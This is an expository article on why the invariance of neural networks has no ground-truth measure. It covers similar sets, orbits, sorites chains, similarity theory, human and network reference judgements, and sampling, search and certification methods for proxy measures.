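# Why a neural network's invariance has no ground-truth measure, and how proxy measures are chosen

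## What does it mean to call a neural network invariant?

A neural network is a computer program trained by an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right. Researchers call a network invariant to some aspect of its input if its output stays the same when only that aspect changes. A photo classifier might be invariant to brightness, and a language model to the wording of a question. Few networks are perfectly invariant to anything, so people who build or deploy one want to measure how invariant it is. They can compute many such measures but have no true value to check them against, a problem that starts with the definition of invariance.

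Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a ship taken from above, first unrotated and then rotated by 90°, 180° and 270°. The first three outputs are "ship" and the last is "barge". An overhead photograph has no natural top edge, so nothing in the scene justifies the change, and the classifier is not invariant to rotation.

The trained classifier is the model, M. Its input space is the set of all inputs M could take, which here means every grid of pixels of the right size, including grids that look like static and that no camera will ever produce. The prediction, M(x), is the label M outputs for an input x. Rotation is the aspect under test.

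Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *ML4ML*, a paper on automated testing of image classifiers, build the definition from sets of inputs. Each set holds inputs that are "largely similar" and differ in one aspect only. The four versions of the ship photograph would belong to one such similar set, and four versions of a harbour photograph to another. Call the sets D1, D2 and so on, through the whole input space. Then:

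Given sets of similar inputs D1, D2, ..., a neural network M is invariant if M(x) = M(y) whenever x and y are in the same set.

The definition applies to text with little change. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) lists an English sentence and its passive form as a pair that should get the same output, along with an image and its 90° rotation.

The definition compares predictions with each other and never with the right answer. It is also all or nothing. One mismatched pair anywhere in the input space refutes invariance, so a classifier that slips on a single photograph in a million gets the same verdict as one that slips on every photograph. That is useless for comparing two real models, and Liao and colleagues therefore write down what a graded answer would look like:

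Level = Υ(M, D1, D2, ...)

Υ, a capital upsilon, stands for a function that would take the model and all its similar sets and return one score, the ideal level. (Liao and colleagues describe it as a level of inconsistency, which is the same scale read from the other end.) They do not say what Υ is. They call the ideal level "almost impossible" to obtain, for three reasons:

- It is difficult to identify all the similar sets and to collect every member of even one of them.
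- The phrase "largely similar" is imprecise and subjective.
- There is no ground-truth function to put in the place of Υ.

What testers compute in practice is a proxy measure, a score within reach that stands in for the ideal level.

Liao's Oxford thesis, *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models* (2024), repeats this wording in one chapter and revises it in another. The revised version replaces the similar sets with operations on an input, such as "turn by i degrees". M is invariant if, for every input x, any two of the operations lead to the same prediction. The ideal level becomes Υ(M, D, T), where D is now the whole input space and T is the type of variation. The obstacles are now that the input space is too large to traverse, that the operations may lack a proper definition, and that the ground-truth function is still missing.

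Defining invariance by operations instead of similarity helps with rotation, because "turn by 10 degrees" means the same to everyone. It helps much less with something like the background of a photograph, because there is no numbered list of operations that change a background, so "operation" is as vague as "similar" was.

Even for small pictures, the number of possible inputs is very large. Liao and colleagues tested many of their classifiers on CIFAR10, a standard collection of colour pictures 32 pixels on a side. Each pixel has three colours with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7398 possible inputs.

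### Groups, orbits and equivariance

For rotation, mathematics provides precisely defined sets of transformations, such as the four quarter turns (0°, 90°, 180° and 270°). Applying any two in succession gives a rotation in the set; for example, 90° and then 270° returns the picture to where it started. The 0° rotation does nothing, and each rotation can be undone by one in the set. A set of operations with these properties, in which the grouping of successive operations also doesn't affect the result, is called a group, and this one is called C4. The rotations from -15° to 15° that Liao and colleagues used in their tests do not form a group, because two successive 10° rotations give 20°, which is outside the range. Such a set is a transformation family, a practical stand-in for the real variation.

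The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that the group's transformations can produce from it. The ship photograph has an orbit of four pictures, while a plain grey square has an orbit of one because turning it changes nothing. Any two orbits are either identical or share no members, so the orbits divide the input space into non-overlapping sets.

*Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) states the general requirements for dividing inputs cleanly into groups of equivalents. Every input must be equivalent to itself. If x is equivalent to y, then y must be equivalent to x. If x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x must be equivalent to z. Belonging to the same orbit always meets these requirements, but being "largely similar" may not.

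Quarter turns have a second advantage. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, chose them because a quarter turn of a square grid only moves pixels to new places, so the similar sets are exactly the orbits. A 45° turn puts pixels between the grid points, and software has to estimate new values from their neighbours, so the turned picture differs from the original in more than its angle. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, found that even networks designed to respect 45° turns did so less and less from layer to layer. They conjecture that errors from the estimated pixels accumulate.

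Groups also make it possible to describe outputs that ought to change. If a network draws a box around the ship, the box should turn when the photograph turns. A network whose output changes in a fixed, predictable way under each operation is equivariant. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, write the condition as

f(ρx(g)x) = ρy(g)f(x) for every operation g and every input x,

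where ρx(g) is what the operation does to the input and ρy(g) is what it does to the output. Invariance is the case in which ρy(g) does nothing, which leaves f(ρx(g)x) = f(x).

One of their examples, the Sobel-X filter, shows the difference between invariance and equivariance. The filter marks places where brightness changes from left to right. Rotating the image by 180° also rotates the filter's output by 180° and reverses every sign, because what was brighter on the right is now brighter on the left. The output changes, so the filter is not invariant to this rotation, but it changes by a rule that holds for every image, so the filter is equivariant to it. No such rule holds for a 90° rotation, because the edges the filter detected before now run horizontally, and it misses them.

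Whether a network counts as invariant also depends on where in the network one looks. Each internal layer computes a list of numbers, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Kvinge and colleagues split a network into a first part, which produces a representation, and a second part, which turns the representation into a label. If the representation is exactly invariant, the prediction must be too, because the second part receives identical numbers. But an invariant prediction does not imply an invariant representation, since the representation of the ship can change with every turn while the label stays "ship". For the same reason, showing that each layer lacks equivariance does not show that the whole network lacks it.

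### Invariance and accuracy

A classifier that outputs "ship" for every input fully satisfies the definition of invariance to rotation, brightness and background. It is useless, though, because its output doesn't depend on whether the photograph contains a ship.

Kvinge and colleagues found that untrained networks with random weights can be more invariant than networks that learned invariance in training or had it built in. They also warn that a network may appear invariant on images from a completely different domain only because it is insensitive to most changes in those images, including rotation.

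The theoretical paper *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015) rules out the worthless classifier that gives every input the same label by requiring selectivity as well as invariance. Invariance means that two inputs have the same representation if one is a transformation of the other, and selectivity means that they have the same representation only if this is so. Selectivity suits representations better than final labels, though, because photographs of two different ships should get the same label even though no rotation turns one ship into the other.

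A more practical remedy is to report two kinds of measure. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that score how well a caption fits an image. It reports the average change in the score when the caption is reworded without changing its meaning, and separately the average drop when an edit makes the caption wrong about an object, a colour or a number. A model that gave every caption the same score would look perfect on the first measure but get zero on the second.

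A useless model can be invariant, and making a good model more invariant can make it worse. Hölzl and colleagues tested this with a version of ConvNeXt, a standard image network, whose final representation consists of four blocks of numbers, one per orientation. Rotating the image by a quarter turn shifts the blocks round by one place and changes nothing else. They compared two final stages for the network, both with the same number of parameters. One passes the four blocks unchanged to the classifying layer. The other first converts them into a summary that is identical for all four orientations of the image, which makes the whole network exactly invariant to these rotations.

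Trained from scratch on nine image collections, the exactly invariant version was on average 4.97 percentage points less accurate. The gap varied widely. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, accuracy was 27.7% against 38.5%, and the ordinary ConvNeXt, which has no built-in rotational symmetry, reached 35.8%. On PCam, a collection of tissue slides with no up or down, the gap was 0.6 points. The difference is presumably because photographs of scenes are nearly always upright, so orientation is a clue that the invariant ending discards. The invariant network still beat the ordinary ConvNeXt on the other eight collections, so a measure of invariance doesn't show whether a network will be more or less accurate.

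Sometimes the task depends on the aspect itself, and then the network should not be invariant to it. In Liao's example, an agricultural model that assesses the size of vegetables should not be invariant to size, whereas a surveillance system should detect a person at any scale. Kvinge and colleagues used only the digits 0 to 8 in one set of tests on rotated handwritten digits, very likely because a 6 upside down is a 9. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) gives a test of whether an invariance is appropriate. Forcing a model's outputs to be constant on each orbit always reduces their spread, but if accuracy also falls, the invariance was the wrong one to impose.

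Liao and colleagues argue that a model should get the same rotation invariance score whether it is used to find vegetables in photos or people in security footage, and that only the level the user needs should differ. That seems right, and it means that a high score isn't necessarily good.

### Two meanings of "no ground truth"

People say a quantity has no ground truth when its value exists but nobody can observe it, as with the average height of everyone alive at midnight last night. They also say it when nobody has defined the quantity precisely. For example, which of two cities is "bigger" has no answer until someone chooses between area and population.

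Measurement science recognises two views of a quantity's true value. Both appear in a note in JCGM's *2.11 true quantity value*, an entry in the international vocabulary that the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology maintains. On the older view, the true value is unique and in practice unknowable. On the other view, every definition of a quantity leaves out some detail, so a set of true values is consistent with it. The uncertainty that comes from this missing detail is called definitional uncertainty, and when it is small enough, the quantity can be treated as having a single true value.

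More data reduces the uncertainty about a quantity that has been defined. For example, a tester who can't try every photograph can try ten thousand, chosen at random, and estimate the result for the rest. But if no one has defined the quantity, more photographs don't help until someone chooses a definition, and two competent people may choose differently.

One obstacle that Liao and colleagues list, the impossibility of collecting all the similar sets, is a problem of observation. The sets exist, at least once someone has settled what "similar" means, but there are too many to go through. The vagueness of "largely similar" and the missing function Υ are gaps in the definition.

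We can check this sorting by removing the obstacles one at a time. Considering only quarter turns removes the vagueness, because the sets of similar images are then exact orbits. Using very small images removes the problem of numbers, because there are few enough to test them all. In one experiment, Schlesinger and colleagues ran all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels through the filters they were studying. Quarter turns group these images into 16,456 orbits, few enough to list on a laptop.

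Suppose two classifiers have labeled every image at every angle. In each orbit, the set of rotated copies of one image, the first classifier gives the same label at every angle except one. The second is consistent on half of the orbits and erratic on the other half. Even though we have every prediction, we can't say which classifier is more invariant until we choose a scoring formula.

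## Why is "similar except in one respect" hard to define?

Most people would agree that a handwritten 6 tilted by 10° differs from the upright 6 only in rotation, so the two pictures belong in the same similar set, and an invariant network gives them the same label. Tilting the 6 by another 10° produces a picture that is as close to the 10° picture as that one is to the upright 6, so it gets the same label too. After 18 steps the 6 is upside down and has become a 9, but the network still has to output "6".

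The argument needs a tolerance, a demand and a fact:

- The tolerance is that two pictures count as similar if they differ only by a rotation of 10° or less.
- The demand is one label for each similar set, as the definition of invariance requires.
- The fact is that a 6 turned by 180° is a 9, which a digit reader should tell apart from a 6.

Write x0 for the upright 6 and x10, x20 and so on for its tilted versions. The tolerance and the demand together give

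M(x0) = M(x10) = M(x20) = ... = M(x180),

so no network can be invariant to rotation and also right about 6s and 9s. A smaller tolerance only makes the chain longer; at 1° it takes 180 steps. Philosophers call a puzzle of this shape a sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but taking enough of them does.

Brightness poses a worse problem. Darkening a photograph in steps of 1% of the full brightness range makes every pixel black within 100 steps, so the ship and harbour photographs both end as the same black rectangle. If a network must give the same label to the pictures before and after each step, it must give every picture the label of the black rectangle, which makes its output constant and the network useless.

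### Orbits and centred sets

The chain links the 6 to the 9 because similar sets overlap. The 10° picture shares one set with the upright 6 and another with the 20° picture. Orbits never overlap, but replacing similar sets with orbits doesn't separate the 6 from the 9 if the group contains the 10° turn. Such a group also contains every repetition of that turn, and 18 repetitions make a half turn, which puts the 6 and the 9 in the same orbit. A group that contains the quarter turn has the same problem, because two quarter turns make a half turn. The group of one-third turns (0°, 120° and 240°) doesn't contain the half turn, but few people need to know how well a digit reader handles digits tilted by 120°.

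Orbits therefore make the definition of "similar" precise, but it can still be wrong. Full rotation doesn't change the class of a ship seen from above, but it can turn a 6 into a 9, and a tester has to know this before choosing the group.

The other solution is to give each set a centre. The tester picks a reference input, makes altered versions of it, and compares each version with the reference. Liao and colleagues' simple baseline score does this by comparing the prediction for a test picture with the predictions for its rotated copies. If the rotations stop at 15°, the set for the upright 6 ends well short of the 9. A chain of small rotations can't extend the set, because the tester never uses the 10° picture as a new centre.

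However, the definition of invariance covers every input the network could take, including a 6 tilted by 10°. If any input may serve as a centre, the chain returns, so the tester has to say which inputs qualify. For digits, the tester can use the convention that people write them upright. An overhead photograph of a ship has no upright position, so in practice whoever assembled the test collection has chosen the centres, and a collection with other angles could give the same network a different score.

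Centred sets are still the more useful fix, though they leave open how far each set should extend from its centre and how to measure that distance.

### Similar in what respect?

Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that calling two things similar means almost nothing unless we specify in what respect. In his example, an onlooker at an airport might group luggage by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination.

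Goodman also showed that counting shared properties doesn't help. Suppose having a property just means belonging to some collection of things. Four photographs can form 16 collections, including the empty one, and any two of the photographs appear together in exactly four of them. With n things, every pair shares 2^(n−2) collections. By this count, the rotated ship is no more like the original ship than the harbour is. To get a different result, someone has to decide that some properties matter more than others.

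"Similar except in rotation" names the respect that may differ but doesn't list the ones that must stay the same. A quarter turn of the ship photograph changes both the ship's heading relative to the frame and the direction of its shadow. Most testers would count both changes as part of the rotation, but someone who wanted to keep the direction of the light fixed would not count the change in the shadow.

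Amos Tversky, a psychologist, turned the dependence on respects into a formula in "Features of Similarity" (1977):

s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A and B are the features of two things, a and b, and f measures how much a group of features matters. Shared features raise the similarity, and features unique to one thing lower it. The weights θ, α and β depend on the task. If α and β differ, a can be more similar to b than b is to a. Tversky asked 69 people to choose between phrases in pairs, and 66 people preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse.

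Similarity judgments also depend on which other options are offered. When Tversky's participants were asked whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most like Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary, presumably because seeing two Nordic countries made people think of geography instead of politics.

In Tversky's example, Jamaica is like Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was like Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. People's similarity judgments aren't reliably symmetric or transitive, so they can't divide inputs cleanly into sets.

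### Letting the output change a little

One can also keep the tolerance and soften the demand for equal outputs. Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues did so in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), for a different purpose. They wanted systems that make decisions about people, such as whom to show an advertisement for a credit card, to treat similar people similarly. Their condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y.

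M(x) is now a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. D measures how far apart two lists are, for example on a scale from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no overlap. The metric d measures how different x and y are for the task. M(x) and M(y) must be no further apart under D than x and y are under d.

Under this condition, the network can label a "6" and a "9" differently even though a chain of small rotations connects them. If d is 0.06 for pictures 10° apart, each step can shift the probabilities by up to 0.06. The 18 steps together allow a shift of 1.08, which is more than enough to go from certainty about "6" to certainty about "9". The network then has to be unsure about digits lying on their sides, which seems right.

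If d is 0.05 per step, however, 18 steps allow a total change of only 0.9, and no network can satisfy the condition and be certain at both ends. The result depends on d, which the formula doesn't provide. Dwork and colleagues take d as given, suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it, and acknowledge that this is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. A network with constant output also satisfies the condition, so they combine it with a separate measure of how useful the decisions are.

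Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a reason to doubt that a formula for distance could replace the regulator. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every picture is closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with another label. With such a distance, one could take a single labelled example of each digit, give every new picture the label of the nearest example, and never make a mistake. Building the distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. The condition of Dwork and colleagues works with a weaker metric, but a simple formula is still unlikely to place the border between a 6 and a 9 correctly.

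### What happens when the sets are too wide

Until about 2018, research on misled image classifiers mostly concerned networks that are too sensitive, where a change too small to notice flips the network's label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the opposite fault. They use an oracle, meaning a human judge or whatever else fixes the true label, to define which changes are permissible. A change to a picture is a nuisance if the oracle's label stays the same, and semantic if it doesn't. A network is excessively invariant if its output stays the same under a semantic change.

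To find such changes, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it keeps all the information in its input, as 1,000 numbers that determine the label and a remainder that doesn't affect it. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remainder from another and ran the network in reverse. Each resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first.

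Poor accuracy doesn't explain this failure. The network's error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 29.5%, against 30.4% for ResNet18, a standard network. A search-based version of the attack produced the same failure in ResNet152, an ordinary network that can't be run backwards.

Tramèr and colleagues then showed that researchers can cause excessive invariance by requiring a network's label to stay the same under changes that are too large. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 1. A common goal was a network whose label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a limit such as 0.4. The images within that limit form a centred set with a radius of 0.4. For at least 87% of the test digits, one published network provably gives the digit's correct label to every image within this radius.

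The proof is correct, but the sets contain pictures of other digits. For each of 100 test digits, Tramèr and colleagues found the closest training picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the test digit to look more like it, within the limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic pictures and 88% of the handmade ones.

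The network with the proof kept the original label on 96% of the automatic pictures. It matched the people's labels on 63% of them, and on 12% of the handmade ones. A tester who computed only the agreement rate (the share of altered inputs that keep the original prediction) would have reported 96%, and would have counted many pictures as successes even though the digit had turned into another digit.

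An undefended network agreed with people's labels more often than networks trained for robustness did. On the automatically generated pictures that people had relabelled, it agreed with them 51% of the time at the 0.4 limit, compared with 8% for one of the robust networks. Training with larger limits led to less agreement with people.

If the distance doesn't match human labels, no choice of radius avoids the problem. Some picture of a digit will be closer to a picture of a different digit than to another picture of the same digit. If the radius is too small to include the other picture of the same digit, the network may mislabel it. A radius large enough to include that picture also includes the different digit, which forces the network to mislabel the different digit.

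### Aspects that don't vary alone

Tests of rotation or brightness use a named operation instead of pixel distances, but the operation usually changes more than its name suggests. When a square photograph is rotated inside a frame of the same size, its corners leave the frame and empty triangles appear at the frame's corners. At 15° this affects about 10% of the area, or roughly 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR10 picture. Software fills the gaps with black or with invented background. If the network's label changes, the cause may be the tilt, the missing corners, or the filling.

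Liao and colleagues point this out about their own tests, and add that changing the brightness may also mean adjusting contrast or rebalancing colours. These extra steps are usually meant to reduce side effects. They suggest that a tester who cares about one of these additional changes should test it as a separate aspect. For rotation, a tester could also blank out the same corners of the unrotated picture and see whether that alone changes the label.

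Even changing only the brightness affects different pictures differently. Brightening a dark photograph makes the objects easier to see, while brightening a pale one washes them out.

Changes of background are even harder to define. Liao calls a variation definable if a tester can describe it explicitly, put a number on it and control it systematically, as with rotation. Pictures of a fish in front of a reef, a kitchen and a car park have no obvious order, so there is no background equivalent of "within 15°". The results are also hard to plot, because the pattern in the plot depends on the order in which someone happened to store the backgrounds.

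Liao, Zhang and Chen (2022), in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, proposed to order backgrounds by meaning. A program for recognising scenes lists the objects in each picture as keywords. A second program counts how often keywords occur together in a large collection, and computes

confidence(a → b) = (share of pictures with both a and b) / (share of pictures with a).

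These values link the keywords in a network of associations. A picture with only the keywords "sky" and "tree" leads to "earth" at 52.1% and "water" at 20.3%, and from there to further keywords. The distance from the original picture to a new background depends on the number or strength of the links between their keywords. Like Tversky's similarity, it also depends on direction. For example, most pictures with a boat contain water, but most pictures with water don't contain a boat. The distance is therefore always measured from the original picture.

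Liao and Chen (2025) published a revised version under the same title at ICCV, a computer vision conference. It still uses keywords to select the backgrounds, but now calculates the distance using a combination of four kinds of image network. For each test picture, they cut out the object and pasted it onto 32 backgrounds from a collection of 20,000. They also tried a generative model that paints a new background around the object, but it sometimes added a fish to the sea or an insect to a flower. Fish and insects were among the nine classes that the tested networks had to recognise, so these pictures no longer differed from the originals only in their background.

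Liao and Chen compared ways of choosing backgrounds on two measures. The first was how varied the resulting tests were, measured by the share of a network's internal units that the test pictures activate. The second was how well three raters agreed when they judged networks from plots of the results, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Random backgrounds activated 68.1% of the units, but kappa was only 0.384. The most similar backgrounds activated 13.3% of the units, with a kappa of 0.906. Keyword selection activated 65.2%, with a kappa of 0.649.

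That is a real gain in repeatability, but it is weaker evidence that the order is correct, because neither figure depends on whether a garden is a bigger change than a road for a picture of a fish. The keyword links also depend on which images are in the collection.

### Asking people

If no formula can determine how far a similar set should reach, people's judgements can be used instead. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a change which doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the network's either. In its experiment, about 2,000 people recruited online looked at pictures for 200 milliseconds each and answered "car" or "not car". The changes tested were in contrast, brightness, focus and colour (in two ways), along with added frost, noise and JPEG compression. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions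 of the same one.

Hu and colleagues placed all the changes on one scale of visual change, from 0 to 1, using formulas that predict how much worse a picture looks to people than the original. Changes that are invisible or improve the picture count as 0. They then looked for the point on the scale where people's performance dropped significantly. They did this once for accuracy and once for consistency, meaning whether people gave the same answer as for the original picture. For the four changes they tested on both ImageNet and CIFAR10, the thresholds were:

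| Change | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, consistency | CIFAR10, accuracy | CIFAR10, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

People evidently tolerate a lot of change, but how much they tolerate differs between image collections. For changes in contrast, the consistency threshold is 0.28 on one collection and 0.86 on the other. Hu and colleagues found that the ImageNet results held up when they recalculated them from random subsets of the pictures, and they warn against applying a threshold from one kind of image to another.

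None of the 13 networks tested met the human standard with 95% confidence, although some came close. Adding noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, another standard network, from 99.53% to 99.08%.

This standard assumes that a glimpse of a fifth of a second is the right comparison, and that "car or not" stands for the task the network will do. It also treats a drop that isn't statistically significant as no effect, so an experiment with fewer participants would probably have produced wider tolerances. A threshold averaged over many pictures can also be too generous for a particular one, such as a picture of a small grey car in frost. The experiment can't settle how far a 6 may tilt, because rotation isn't among the eight changes and the quality formulas behind the scale suit blur and noise much better than rotation.

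### Asking a second network

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, replace the person with another network. Tests of robustness, they argue, already rely on a reference observer, normally a human, to say which changes are meaningless, and any network can fill that role. Their measure is STIR, short for Similarity Through Inverted Representations. It works as follows:

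1. Take a batch of real pictures, X, and a reference network, m1.
2. For each picture x, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until m1 computes nearly the same representation as it does for x. The results form a second batch, X′.
3. Run both batches through the network under test, m2, and compute how similar its two sets of representations are.
4. Repeat with new batches and average.

STIR(m2 | m1) is the average of S(m2(X), m2(X′)), where S is an existing index of similarity between representations that reaches 1 for a perfect match.

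If X′ had to match exactly, the reference network would divide all inputs into non-overlapping sets, and there would be no chain. Exact matches are hard to find, so Nanda and colleagues accept a small relative error. With that tolerance, neighbouring sets can overlap again, but centring each set on a real picture prevents a chain.

In one experiment, pairs of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR10 differed only in their random starting weights. With ordinary training, STIR was 0.61 in one direction and 0.56 in the other, although the usual comparison of the networks' representations on real pictures gave 0.97. The networks respond similarly to ordinary photographs but differ in which changes they ignore. With adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to cause errors, STIR was 0.93 to 0.94.

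Here too, the score depends on which network is the reference. An ordinary network scored 0.51 with an adversarially trained one as the reference, and the score was 0.41 with the roles reversed. The choice of pictures affects the score even more. When the search for X′ also pushed the tested network's representations apart, every score fell below 0.1, including those of the adversarially trained pairs.

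A high STIR score means that the tested network is invariant to the changes that the reference is invariant to, which is good only if those are the right changes. They may not be, since a network tested by Jacobsen and colleagues was invariant to differences between objects that any person would tell apart.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared a network's invariances with human judgement. People were shown pictures that a ResNet50 treats as equivalent and sorted them into 12 categories. Adversarial training made the pictures easier for people to recognise, but the network's invariances still didn't fully carry over to people or to other networks.

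In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures designed to make two adversarially trained classifiers disagree, so that one might answer "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people chose between the two labels. The four classifiers matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other people matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

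The classifiers' average agreement with people had to be close to 50% by design, because on each picture one of the two classifiers must agree with a given person and the other must not. One classifier could still have agreed with people more often than the others, but none did. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on the same pictures.

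## How are the sets of similar inputs approximated when they cannot be listed?

Even if everyone agreed on what "similar except in rotation" means, nobody could list the sets of similar inputs. The set for the ship photograph would contain the ship at every heading, in the same water and light, but the camera took only one of those pictures. Every other photograph the classifier might receive has its own set, and most of those photographs don't exist yet.

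Going through every possible grid of pixels doesn't help, because no rule picks out the few that look like photographs. Ordinary software often has a rule for rejecting invalid inputs. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a square-root function, which can reject a negative number. But an image classifier accepts any grid of the right size, so a network that recognises animals will label a photograph of a car as some animal.

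It is also often unclear whether a given input belongs to a set of similar inputs. Two overhead photographs from an archive may show one ship that has turned or two ships of the same design, and it may be impossible to tell which from the pixels. Testers therefore rarely search for the members of a set. They make some of them, or look for places where members occur together.

### Transformation families

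The usual way to make members is to apply a transformation family to a test set. Liao and colleagues take inputs x1, x2, ..., xm and a list of operations t0, t1, ..., tn, one of which leaves the input unchanged. For each input xi they build the set

D̃i = {t0(xi), t1(xi), ..., tn(xi)}.

Rotating a CIFAR10 test image from -15° to 15° in steps of 1° gives 31 versions of it. The 10,000 test images then give 310,000 inputs, which is a manageable number, and the tester knows which set each input belongs to.

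The sets are limited to what the operations can produce. For example, software turns the ship's shadow with the ship, which wouldn't happen if the real ship turned. The sets also leave out angles between the steps and every photograph outside the test set. Someone must also be able to write the operations down, so Liao and Chen first had to put backgrounds in order by meaning.

### What a random sample can establish

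Suppose a tester draws a photograph at random from a large collection, draws an angle at random between -15° and 15°, and checks whether the label matches the label of the unrotated photograph. After 300 independent draws, the tester has found no mismatch. If the true share of mismatches is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^300.

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 draws is about 4.9%, and it is smaller for any higher rate. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other large samples without a failure, the 95% bound is about 3 divided by the number of draws, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws.

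The draws have to be independent. Ten photographs at 30 angles each also make 300 tests, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the collection, because a network that passes the test for a photograph at one angle is more likely to pass it at another.

The bound applies only to that collection and that range of angles, so it does not cover a 20° turn or photographs from a different satellite. It also limits only the average failure rate over all pairs of photograph and angle, which can be low even if many photographs have some angle at which the network fails.

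### Searching for the worst case

Finding the worst angle requires a search. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared three search methods, using rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width and height. The first, a grid search, tried 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per picture. The second drew ten combinations at random and kept the worst. The third started from a random combination and took 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's error.

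The table gives the percentage of pictures that the networks labelled correctly. "Augmented" networks had seen randomly rotated and shifted pictures in training.

| Test | CIFAR10, standard | CIFAR10, augmented | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged picture | 92.6 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| One random combination | 60.9 | 90.9 | 63.4 | 68.6 |
| Worst of ten random | 20.1 | 79.9 | 47.8 | 50.6 |
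| Step-by-step search | 62.7 | 85.9 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Grid of 775 | 2.8 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 32.9 |

The standard CIFAR10 network is right about 61% of the time under a random combination and 3% of the time under the worst one on the grid. The choice of search can also change which network scores higher. A network that Engstrom and colleagues trained to resist small pixel changes did slightly worse than the standard one on random combinations (58.3%) but slightly better on the grid (6.0%).

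The step-by-step search did no better than a single random draw on the standard CIFAR10 network. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's error against angle and shift and found many small peaks, so a search that only climbs gets stuck on a low peak. On the augmented ImageNet network, accuracy under this search was as high as on unchanged pictures, so a tester who used only this search might have concluded that rotation did no harm.

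Failures were also unevenly spread across pictures. If every CIFAR10 picture had the same 39% chance of failing under a random combination, fewer than 1% of pictures would survive ten draws. Since 20% did, some pictures must pass under most combinations while others fail under many. Even a low overall failure rate can include failures for every picture. With a 1% failure rate over a grid of 775 combinations, every picture could fail under seven of them, and a random sample could easily miss this.

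Cropped corners explain little of the drop in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues padded the CIFAR10 images with enough black that nothing left the frame, and trained a network on them. Grid search still reduced its accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6%.

A grid leaves gaps, and a network that is right at 3° and 5° can still be wrong at 4°, because the angles that cause errors don't form one continuous range. These gaps may not matter much in practice. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly in the experiments that used it.

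### Proving invariance over a range

Certification closes the gaps by calculation. A simple version works as follows:

1. Take one photograph and a narrow range of angles, such as 0° to 1°. For each pixel, work out the lowest and highest brightness it can have as the picture turns through that range.
2. Pass these limits through the network, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1.
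3. Compare the limits on the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "ship" is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, the network outputs "ship" at every angle in the range.
4. Move on to the next range, until the ranges together cover -15° to 15°.

The limits are usually too wide. In the second step, the output reaches 1.1 only if a is at its highest while b is at its lowest, and there may be no angle at which both happen. The excess tends to grow with each layer. If the final scores overlap, the network may fail somewhere in the range, or the limits may be too wide to show that it doesn't. The tester can split the range into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation on each, which takes more computing time.

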